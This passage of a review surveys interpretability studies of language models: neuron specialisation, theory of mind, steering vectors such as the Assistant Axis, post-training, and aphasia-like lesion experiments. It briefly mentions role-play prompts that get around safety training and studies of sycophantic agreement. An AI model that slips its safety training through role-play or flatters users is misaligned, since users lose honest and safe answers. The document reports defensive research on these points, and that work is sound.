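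The effect of model size is harder to assess. Among the six large models, tasks in the same domain overlapped between 3.5 and 5.9 times as much as tasks in different domains. This ratio did not rise steadily from 24 to 123 billion parameters, and the 24-billion model and one 70-billion model both had the lowest ratio. In GPT-2 Small, only language was separate. The five models that Hanna and colleagues studied are larger than GPT-2 Small but smaller than the other six. Nobody has reported the 46-task analysis for them, and running it would show whether the separation appears at that scale.

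How unified a domain appears also depends on how similar its tasks are, which doesn't always favour the neuron study. Comparing years and adding numbers would both count as formal reasoning in the 46-task scheme, yet Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for the two tasks didn't overlap especially much. Most of the arithmetic tasks in the later study are more alike, such as the same sums in digits and in words.

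Together, the studies support a partial separation. The neurons that most influence a grammatical choice are mostly different from those that most influence a reasoning answer. The evidence is strongest at the last position before the answer, where Han and colleagues looked. It is much weaker for the earlier positions, where a model reads the problem and where one would most expect language and reasoning to share neurons.

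### Why training might separate abilities

One explanation of specialised areas in the brain is that using few neurons for each task saves energy. Ordinary training doesn't push a language model to save energy in this way, so Han and colleagues conclude that the need to save energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Their results support this if one accepts that the models are specialised.

One hypothesis is that separating language from reasoning reduces interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel might require grammar, logic to narrow down the suspects, a guess at someone's motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals would get mixed up. Interference could also slow learning, because an update that improves one ability can damage another that shares its neurons.

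The argument about mixed signals fits results from toy networks, where overlap does the most harm to features that are active together but vary independently. It also fits the finding that language was the most separate domain, because a model needs grammar during every kind of written reasoning, while problems about sums and problems about feelings can occur in different texts. The argument about learning seems weaker. The classic experiments on such interference trained a network on one task and then on another, which made it forget the first. Language models mostly train on mixed text throughout, which should limit this kind of forgetting.

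A simpler possibility is that different tasks use different neurons because they need different information, even if sharing neurons would do no harm. A neuron that detects plural subjects can't help with a syllogism, so training would not push the model to use it for one. Han and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. One way to do so would be to train two models on the same amount of each kind of material, combining the kinds within single texts for one model and keeping them in separate texts for the other. If simultaneous use drives separation, the first model should end up more specialised.

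The paper also suggests that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it independently. It compares this to wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats. The comparison is looser for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. If people's writing tends to keep calculation apart from gossip, a model could learn some of that division from the text.

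It is also unclear whether separation makes a model better. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might reason better if formal and functional abilities were as distinct in them as they are in people. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models already separate the two and still reason less reliably than they write, separation alone is not enough. The comparison between GPT-2 and the six large models doesn't settle this, since separation could help a model reason or could simply develop as a model learns more skills. Han and colleagues cite one attempt to build in the separation by training the experts of a mixture-of-experts model to specialise like brain networks. This made the model easier to interpret and steer and preserved its reasoning performance.

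## How social conventions enter the choice of words

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks and found weaker evidence of separate neurons for social reasoning than for any other domain. Polite language depends on social reasoning because a writer has to judge a relationship before putting that judgement into words.

### What the conventions require

Register is the style of language that suits a situation, such as the formal style of a contract or the slang in a text to a friend. Politeness covers the ways people show respect and avoid imposing on each other, including the choice between formal and familiar address. Turn-taking conventions govern when to speak and when to stop. Implied meaning is what a speaker conveys without stating it, as when someone answers "Are you coming tonight?" with "I have to work" to mean no.

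An indirect request such as "Could you send me the keys?" relies on both implied meaning and politeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which studies how politeness affects language models, classifies such requests as negative politeness, the linguistic term for wording that softens an imposition.

In French, one judgement about the reader can change most of a short message:

| | To a client | To a friend |
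|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Bonjour Madame | Salut Léa |
| Request | Pourriez-vous m'envoyer les clés ? | Tu peux m'envoyer les clés ? |
| "Please" | s'il vous plaît | s'il te plaît |

Grammar explains only some of these changes. Once the writer has chosen *tu*, the verb needs the matching ending. But grammar would also allow "Pourrais-tu m'envoyer les clés ?", which is familiar but still rather careful. The writer chooses the plainer "Tu peux" and the greeting "Salut" because they suit a friend. A model therefore has to apply the same judgement at several points in the message. For example, "Salut Madame" is grammatical but would be a social mistake.

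Korean speakers mark their relationship to the listener in the verb ending. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) describes six styles, two of which are falling out of use. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes that Japanese speakers often leave out the word for "you" and begin a request with a short apology. Because languages express politeness in different ways, a model can't learn it as one list of words to translate.

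### Other minds and implied meaning

To hear "I have to work" as a refusal, a listener has to consider why the speaker said it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for implied meaning. They compared a "functional specialisation" hypothesis, in which the mechanisms are different, with a "functional integration" hypothesis, in which the two abilities share a substantial part of their mechanisms and the language model has something like a general model of the social world.

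The researchers first compared the accuracy of 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about implied meaning, including irony, metaphor and indirect speech. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted scores on implied meaning better than two general language tests did. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers controlled for model size only by grouping models into three broad bands. Models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters both counted as small, so differences in general ability could explain much of the pattern.

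For a more direct test, they looked inside 20 of the models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 short items modelled on stories that neuroscientists had used in brain scanners. The items belonged to four sets:

- **False beliefs and desires:** Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to say where Tom will look first. One control story is about an out-of-date bus timetable.
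- **Irony and deceit:** A driver stuck in traffic says "Great, we'll be early". In the control stories, the remark is literal or has nothing to do with the situation.
- **Economic games:** A glitch turns a fair offer into one euro, and the other player rejects it. The target question asks what that player believes, and the control question asks how much money he will get.
- **Moral intent:** Someone urges a friend onto a ledge that she knows is unsafe. In the control story, she steps onto it herself while taking a photograph.

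With each set, the researchers ran a localiser on the model's units (the coordinates of its residual stream) at the last token before the answer, and kept at most the top 1%. A stricter version kept only units that distinguished every type of target story from every type of control. Together with combinations of the sets, this gave eight localisers. The researchers then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on the question sets where it had scored above chance. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of the least responsive units.

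### How strong the effects are

Averaged over models and localisers, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and by 0.30 on implied meaning. These estimates come from a type of regression that normally uses log-odds. On that scale, a model that started at 60% on both would fall to about 54% on theory of mind and 53% on implied meaning.

Zeroing the least responsive units did about three quarters as much damage, so most of the damage was not specific to the theory-of-mind units. The extra damage from zeroing the theory-of-mind units was 0.06 for theory of mind and 0.07 for implied meaning, or less than two percentage points for the same model.

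The results vary greatly between localisers. The first two columns of numbers show the extra harm compared with zeroing the least responsive units, and the last column shows the harm to the two general language tests compared with the intact model. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Localiser | Theory of mind | Implied meaning | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
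| False beliefs and desires | 0.27* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
| False beliefs and desires, strict | 0.14 | 0.15* | 0.18 |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Irony and deceit, strict | −0.12 | −0.13* | 0.03 |
| Moral intent | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Beliefs and irony together, strict | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| All four sets together | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The games localiser produces nearly all of the average effect. Without it, the mean extra harm over the other seven localisers is only about 0.01 for each ability. It is also the only localiser whose units clearly harmed general language. In the published example, the answer to the target question is about a person's motives, while the answer to the control question is something like "1 Euro", so the localiser may partly have found units that prepare a certain kind of answer.

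The false-belief localiser provides better evidence. Its units mattered more than the control units for both abilities, without clear damage to general language. But the study used only two language tests, so its estimates for language are imprecise. Even averaged over all the localisers, the results didn't show that the units matter more for implied meaning than for language in general.

The units that the irony localiser selected mattered no more than the control units, although this localiser should have been the most relevant to implied meaning. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible reason is that the right answer was always "ironic" or "deceitful" for the target stories and always "literal" or "meaningless" for the controls. The localiser would therefore also select units that only help to produce those words, and the units it selected were concentrated in the last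 layers, where one would expect such units.

The researchers also tested 13 of the 20 models on analogies and on tracking which object is in which box. Zeroing units from the false-belief and games localisers impaired box tracking about as much as theory of mind, while the effect on analogies was less consistent. The story about Tom also requires the model to track his keys from the bowl to the drawer. Some of what theory of mind and implied meaning share may therefore be a general, not specifically social, ability to keep track of things.

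The study used far more material than Jamaa and colleagues, who found no such effect. It still zeroed its units, so the objection about outliers applies here too. The evidence favours some sharing, but the effect is small and depends heavily on the choice of localiser.

### Directions for tone and role

Researchers can also look for a manner of speaking without first locating units, by comparing a model's vectors when it speaks in that manner with its vectors when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this for character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces two groups of activations, with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

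$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Steering means adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also use $v$ to monitor a model by measuring how far its current residual stream vector points along $v$.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to look for informal register in Gemma 2 9B. To avoid finding features that only respond to slang words, they chose words with both an ordinary and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". For English, Hebrew and Russian, they listed the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two uses. Ten features at layer 20 were on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the three lists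 never had more than seven features in common. However, 210 features were on only one list, so most of the signal was specific to one language.

The researchers then steered the model with the average of the ten shared directions. Its writing became less formal in all three languages and in six others that had not been used to find the directions. Across those six, the average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned the scores, which matched human ratings only moderately well. The steered model often used local slang instead of translating English expressions.

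The shared directions may represent more than register. "Straight fire" is also more enthusiastic than "a big fire", and Kialy and colleagues accept that their features may carry meaning and emotion too. They tested German, which has a formal and a familiar "you", but measured overall formality and did not report whether the pronouns changed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped roles in a similar way. They told three open models to play 275 characters and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each character. In every model, the roles varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to characters such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant manner was close to the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is the average vector for that manner minus the average for the other roles.

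Steering along this axis changed both the models' style and how they described themselves. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. A role seems to come with a style, much as writing to a client in French calls for *vous* and "Bonjour Madame".

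### What else steering changes

Steering a model along the direction for one manner usually changes other manners too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.007 for random directions.

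A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. Initiative and depth of explanation rose together as concision fell, or fell together as concision rose. In unsteered answers, the main pattern explained at most 10% of the variation, so steering links behaviours that otherwise vary more independently.

Overlap between directions cannot fully explain the side effects of steering. Overlap is symmetric, so on its own it predicts that two directions' side effects on each other will have the same sign. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Later layers must be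 transforming the added direction in ways that a comparison of directions does not capture.

Steering can also make the content worse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 44 for relevance, while answers to two kinds of prompt asking for the same traits scored 79 and 82. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49. Those averages include attempts to imitate public figures, which steering did badly, so changing only the tone may do less harm. But in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of how comprehensible emotionally steered text was also depended strongly on the strength of the steering. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that coherence declined as researchers combined more traits.

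A gentler intervention can avoid much of this cost. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for how far a vector $h$ must point along the Assistant Axis $v$, taken here to have length one:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$ when $h \cdot v$ is 2 and changes nothing when $h \cdot v$ is 6. Applying it at several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using those same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

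### What post-training adds

The assistant's manner is a learned convention. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may respond to a question with more questions or write both sides of a conversation. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and judgements of its answers, and it learns to reply as an assistant and to end its turn.

Much of the assistant role seems to exist before tuning. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on role-playing answers written by the tuned version, and found that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles when it reads them, though not that it would adopt them. The researchers also steered two base models along the assistant axis from their tuned versions and had them complete "My job is to". Steering towards the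 assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a spiritual purpose less often. The assistant appears to build on helpful human characters in the training text, with the idea of being an AI added later.

Deference to the user shows a similar pattern. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion in a base model and its tuned version. The ten strongest heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, but a comparison of all the early heads also suggested an increase of about a third. The heads that retrieve the answer to the question hardly changed.

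Other comparisons mostly agree that post-training puts existing parts to new use:

- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models store the same facts in similar places before and after tuning, though tuned models also develop some new representations of them.
- *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) took vectors that represent an instruction from tuned models and added them to the base versions. Three base models then performed the tasks nearly as well as the tuned ones did with the same vectors.
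- In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations throughout on web text. On instructions, they differed in the later layers.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects, and training on preferred answers made a model bypass an ability without removing it. Some studies report deeper changes. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that tuning changed which relationships attention heads capture and rotated the representations in the MLPs.

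The evidence for reuse is therefore good but somewhat one-sided. Researchers who test a tuned model's direction in its base version, or compare the same heads in both, can find a part that was already there but may miss a new one. Most of these studies also examined facts or instructions, not manner. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models tend to write formally even in neutral contexts, but this doesn't show how much of the formality comes from post-training and how much from the edited prose in the original training text.

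### Following a convention and representing its reason

A model could write *vous* because the message begins with "Madame", without representing anything about the relationship. Tests of models' output show whether they follow the convention, and the results are mixed. People of lower status tend to say "I" more and "we" less than people of higher status. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), most models reproduced this pattern in simulated conversations, but Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 did not. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that models adjusted their style to a social group but often caricatured it.

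A harder output test would use cases where the usual cue conflicts with the reason for the convention. Suppose an employee is writing to a company director who has asked all her staff to call her *tu*. The word "director" suggests *vous*, but the relationship calls for *tu*. A model that gets many such cases right, with unfamiliar combinations of facts, must be using more than the job title.

Probes can show whether information about the relationship is present before the model writes anything. A probe in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) predicted the appropriate level of Japanese politeness with 96% accuracy from a small model's vector at the end of the prompt. But the dataset had only 56 items, with about 17 held out for each test, and the probe may have relied on particular words in the descriptions.

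Changing the model's representation of the relationship would be more informative. If the model uses that representation, replacing "client" with "friend" internally should change the greeting, pronoun, verb ending and phrasing together, along with the model's answer to a question about who the reader is. But some of these could change without the others. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model named a French author but continued the passage in Spanish. A model might likewise call the reader a friend but keep writing *vous*. Steering for informality tests only the style, and Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only the understanding of other people's words, so neither study shows whether a model's representation of the relationship determines how it addresses the reader.

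## What happens to language when parts of a model are removed

Researchers can remove parts of a model and study the language it still produces, but the results look contradictory. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes how two groups found in 2019 that transformers could lose most of their attention heads with little harm, and how later work found that large models could work without many of their attention layers. Yet zeroing three or four well-chosen units can reduce a large model's output to noise.

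### Redundancy and self-repair

One reason a model can still work after a head is removed is redundancy, where several parts supply the same information. If three heads carry the word "Madame" to the position where the model chooses a verb ending, disabling one leaves two. Another reason is self-repair, where later parts contribute more once an earlier part is gone. A later head might normally add little about formality because an earlier head has already added that information to the residual stream. Disabling the earlier head changes the later head's input, and the later head may then supply the information.

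In an early example from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed one attention layer, another layer often made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda reported in 2024 that this repair is incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt.

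Some of the repair comes from rescaling and doesn't require any remaining component to change its output. A transformer rescales the final residual-stream vector to a standard length before converting it into token scores. Suppose two components add vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, so that their sum has length 5. Removing the first leaves a vector of length 4, and the rescaling then makes the second component's contribution 25% larger than before.

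Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. This often produced faulty language in models with about a billion parameters, but damage more than about 70% of the way through the layers had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When they damaged several layers together, zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix made 41% of the responses repeat themselves in loops.

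A model may still write well without a layer because other layers can take over the linguistic work that layer was doing. The test may also be too coarse to detect small errors. Eight of the neurons that help Pythia-1B choose between singular and plural verbs are in its last two layers, and a checklist of clinical symptoms could easily miss a few wrong verb endings.

### A few units that everything depends on

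Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose loss disables a model. They added random noise to the input, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order. They measured the damage with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 10. The researchers stopped adding units to the set once perplexity rose at least tenfold.

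Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to sharply raise perplexity in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 72B, zeroing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 22,400. The largest rise, to about $6 \times 10^{21}$, was in Gemma 7B, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a 72-billion-parameter model. The smallest rise, from 7 to 101, came from zeroing 45 units in Qwen2.5 32B.

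The collapse is sudden. For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical units:

| Critical units zeroed | Perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | about 1,586,000 | about 387,000 |

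Any one of the four units was enough to keep either model working, so even the critical units have backups. This resolves much of the contradiction, because a model can lose many parts if others cover for them but fails when it loses every part that can do one essential job. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Without the four units, both models did worse than that, so they were confidently predicting wrong tokens.

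The critical units probably do something that isn't specific to language. Without them, three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on tests of mathematics, computer code, science and factual knowledge. The same units were critical whether the researchers used English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish text to find them. Because every ability failed together, the experiment can't show what the units contribute to language in particular, though Qin and colleagues conclude that they control core language processing.

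Most of the critical units are outputs of the matrix that writes an MLP's result to the residual stream, so they are coordinates of that result, although the paper calls them neurons. They could be the outliers that Hanna and colleagues warned about, since a unit with very large activations also tends to change more when noise is added to the input. Qin and colleagues reply that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This is a weak reply, because an unusually large activation is large at any precision. Their better evidence is that ranking units by activation size did not find the critical sets in three large models, even after 1,000 units.

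The number of critical units also varies between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested two models that take both images and text. Masking five MLP neurons disabled LLaVA-1.5 7B, while InstructBLIP 7B failed only after losing at least 1,200.

### Searching for damage that resembles aphasia

Perplexity measures how badly a model fails but not what kinds of language errors it makes. Clinicians have a detailed vocabulary for such errors in people. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out function words and word endings, though they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, substitute wrong words, and have trouble understanding others.

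*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* looked for damage that produces either kind of speech. The researchers used transcripts from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech. The speakers had either retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. After removing duplicates, they had 1,152 transcripts from people with aphasia and 867 from people without it. The researchers gave the same two requests to 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Pythia and Qwen3.5 families.

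They also trained a classifier that assigns a text to one of five classes: normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder types, and "model scrambles", meaning machine noise such as stray brackets and endless loops. The classifier was 83% accurate on held-out human and machine texts that appeared only once in the data. It separated people from machines very well, identifying 254 of 255 scrambles and mislabelling only two human transcripts as scrambles. But it identified only 38% of the Wernicke transcripts that had no duplicates. Most of the speakers in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may be less accurate on new speakers.

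To find damaging heads, the researchers disabled each attention head separately and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier assigned to the target, such as Broca's aphasia. They then disabled heads together, adding them in that order until the probability exceeded 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads they could while keeping the probability above 0.5.

This search succeeded in 38 of 42 cases across seven of the models, each tested with two requests and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). Across all 11 models, it succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, and the other 12 produced scrambles. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged models' answers. Disabling 101 heads in Llama 2 13B reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The model still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

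The heads for the two main types of aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's, overlapped heavily. For the same model and request, the larger set typically contained 54% of the heads in the smaller one. In total, the two sets shared three times as many heads as chance would predict.

### Whether these heads are the seat of a function

The paper concludes that the search isolated language functions in particular circuits. But a search for heads whose removal produces aphasia-like text may find some even if they have no special role in grammar or meaning. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, which can form about $10^{308}$ different sets. Even if removing only one set in a billion billion produced a Broca-like Cinderella story, there would still be about $10^{290}$ such sets.

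The controls rule out some simpler explanations. The scramble class and the experts' labels make it unlikely that most of the successes are noise. For the Cinderella request, the researchers also required most models to answer yes when asked whether they knew the story. This rules out a complete collapse, although a damaged model could answer yes while retaining little of the story. Methods guided by statistics from the transcripts succeeded in at most 10 of the 42 cases, so not all damage produces aphasia-like text. However, that comparison favours the new search, because the same classifier guided the search and judged its success.

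The strongest evidence against grammar or meaning being located in a particular set of heads comes from the paper's transfer tests. If a set of heads produced grammar, disabling it should make the model's answers to any question ungrammatical. The researchers gave the damaged models the other request and five new prompts, such as describing a childhood memory. The targeted type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers.

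The general damage did carry over. The damaged models typically got 4 of 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The disabled heads matter for more than language, since the damaged models also did worse on factual questions. The log-probability of the right answer typically fell by 0.89, which reduced its probability to about 41% of the original value.

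Another experiment disabled the heads only while the model wrote its answer, leaving them intact while it read the request. The targeted type of deficit then disappeared in 53 of 54 cases. If these heads built sentences, disabling them during writing should still have caused the deficit, so the damage probably works mainly by disrupting how the model reads the request.

The paper attributes the overlap between the Broca and Wernicke sets to entanglement between the two functions, but there is also a simpler explanation. The classifier's five probabilities add up to one. If disabling a head makes an answer look less like normal speech, the other four probabilities must rise in total, and those of Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia may well rise together. Heads whose removal causes general damage would then rank highly in both searches.

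Repeating the search with a reworded request would test the claim better. If the heads are responsible for a function, the search should return mostly the same heads. Researchers could also search for a target unrelated to any language function, such as text that sounds like a weather forecast. If that search succeeded just as often, success with aphasia would be weak evidence about how a model organises language.

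### Steering a model towards aphasic speech

The researchers also tried to produce aphasic speech without removing anything. They steered each model at one layer, using the difference between its average vector for Broca or Wernicke transcripts and its average vector for normal transcripts.

This steering transferred much better to prompts that the researchers had not used to choose its layer or strength. Two experts labelled the answers, and at least one recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of the 76 answers steered towards it, and Wernicke's in 44 of 77. They saw Wernicke's in only 9 of the answers steered towards Broca's, and Broca's in only 13 of those steered towards Wernicke's. Many of the other answers were scrambled.

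The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with a typical cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical directions. Most of each direction represents what the two kinds of speech have in common. After the researchers removed this common part, the remainders pointed away from each other. Adding only the Wernicke remainder made the classifier choose Wernicke's aphasia in every model.

These results show that the models represent differences between types of aphasic speech, and that those representations can control their writing. They don't show that steering disables a language function. An actor can imitate halting speech without losing any ability to speak, and adding a direction for Broca's aphasia may work the same way as adding one for slang.

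The researchers also tried to reverse the damage from disabled heads by removing the aphasia direction. The targeted type of answer disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were scrambles. Removing random directions made the targeted type disappear almost as often. Almost any further change therefore turned the aphasia-like answers into something else.

### Damaged models whose errors do not resemble aphasia

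Roll and colleagues damaged five small models in many ways, without searching for a particular result. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in each matrix at each layer, then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts for a list of clinical symptoms. For comparison, Gemini also scored 6,000 AphasiaBank texts, a sixth of them from people without aphasia.

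| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Of 306 human texts, 50 fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

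Some of the difference may come from how each token was selected. Roll and colleagues always took the most probable token and did not penalise repetition. *Language Impairment* reports that several undamaged models get stuck in loops under these conditions, so its researchers lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared. Roll and colleagues accept that the loops and the combinations of symptoms depend on their choice. It is less clear how that choice would explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words.

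### Matching individual patients

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result on a narrower task. The researchers used a standard test in which people name 175 pictures. A patient shown a cat might say "dog" (a semantic error), "mat" (a formal error, a real word that only sounds similar), an invented word or nothing. They counted seven kinds of response, including correct ones, from 278 patients. They then tried to reproduce each patient's counts by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text.

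They added noise to one layer at a time, multiplying each affected weight by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2. This increases the average squared weight by a factor of $1 + \sigma^2$, or 2.2 to 5, and changes the sign of between 18% and 31% of the weights. A noisy layer can add a large wrong vector to the residual stream, which later layers then have to process, whereas a zeroed layer adds nothing. This difference may help explain why noise in one layer could disable this 13-billion-parameter model, while Roll and colleagues could zero parts of a layer in a 7-billion-parameter model without visible harm.

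For 97.8% of patients, some setting matched at least six of the seven counts to within the variation expected if the patient took the test again. But the researchers chose each patient's best match from 200,000 runs, with 50 random versions of each of 4,000 settings. With one random version of each setting, the figure averaged 90.9%. When they took the median result across the random versions of each patient's best setting, the figure fell to 55.8%. Five settings drawn at random were enough to match 35% of patients, compared with 26% of artificial profiles that kept each count's range but broke the links between counts. The links therefore make patients' profiles easier to match, but the size of the search accounts for much of the 97.8%.

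The location of the damage within a layer hardly mattered. Limiting the noise to units that a localiser had linked to picture naming changed the share of matched patients by about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues claim only that the model's outputs correspond to the patients', not that the model and the patients fail for the same reason.

A damaged model could make as many semantic errors as patients do, but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared the results picture by picture, using 88 patients and eight kinds of response. For six kinds, the pictures that produced that response most often in patients also tended to do so in the damaged model, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. For formal errors and for invented words unrelated to the target, the correlations were about 0.1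 and not statistically significant.

The researchers had predicted those two exceptions because LLaVA has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds. Their prediction about formal errors was not entirely independent, because the earlier study had already found that the model made too few of them. The six correlations may also partly reflect properties of the words themselves. For example, "stethoscope" and "microscope" are long, fairly rare words that were hard for both patients and the model.

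### Why the aphasia studies disagree

The studies set different tasks and, more importantly, chose which damage to report in different ways:

| | *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Roll and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Telling a story or giving instructions | Description, comprehension and repetition | Naming pictures |
| Damage | Zeroing selected attention heads | Zeroing weights in one matrix | Adding noise to one layer |
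| Measure | A classifier's label for one answer | How often each symptom occurs | Counts of seven kinds of response |
| Damage reported | A set of heads that reaches the target | All the damage tested | The best of 200,000 runs for each patient |

Two of these studies test whether some kind of damage can make a model resemble a patient, while Roll and colleagues test whether damaged models usually do. Both sets of findings can be true, and Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance to particular types of aphasia when they selected for it. Picture naming also makes a match easier, because a one-word answer leaves no room for loops, missing function words or drifting off topic.

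The unselected damage is more informative about how a model organises language. Brain damage produces recognisable syndromes without anyone searching for them, partly because a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue and the brain's language areas lie close together. Roll and colleagues found that damage to attention and damage to MLPs had slightly different effects, but neither produced the combinations of symptoms that clinicians see in people.

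## What shared representations mean for explaining model behaviour

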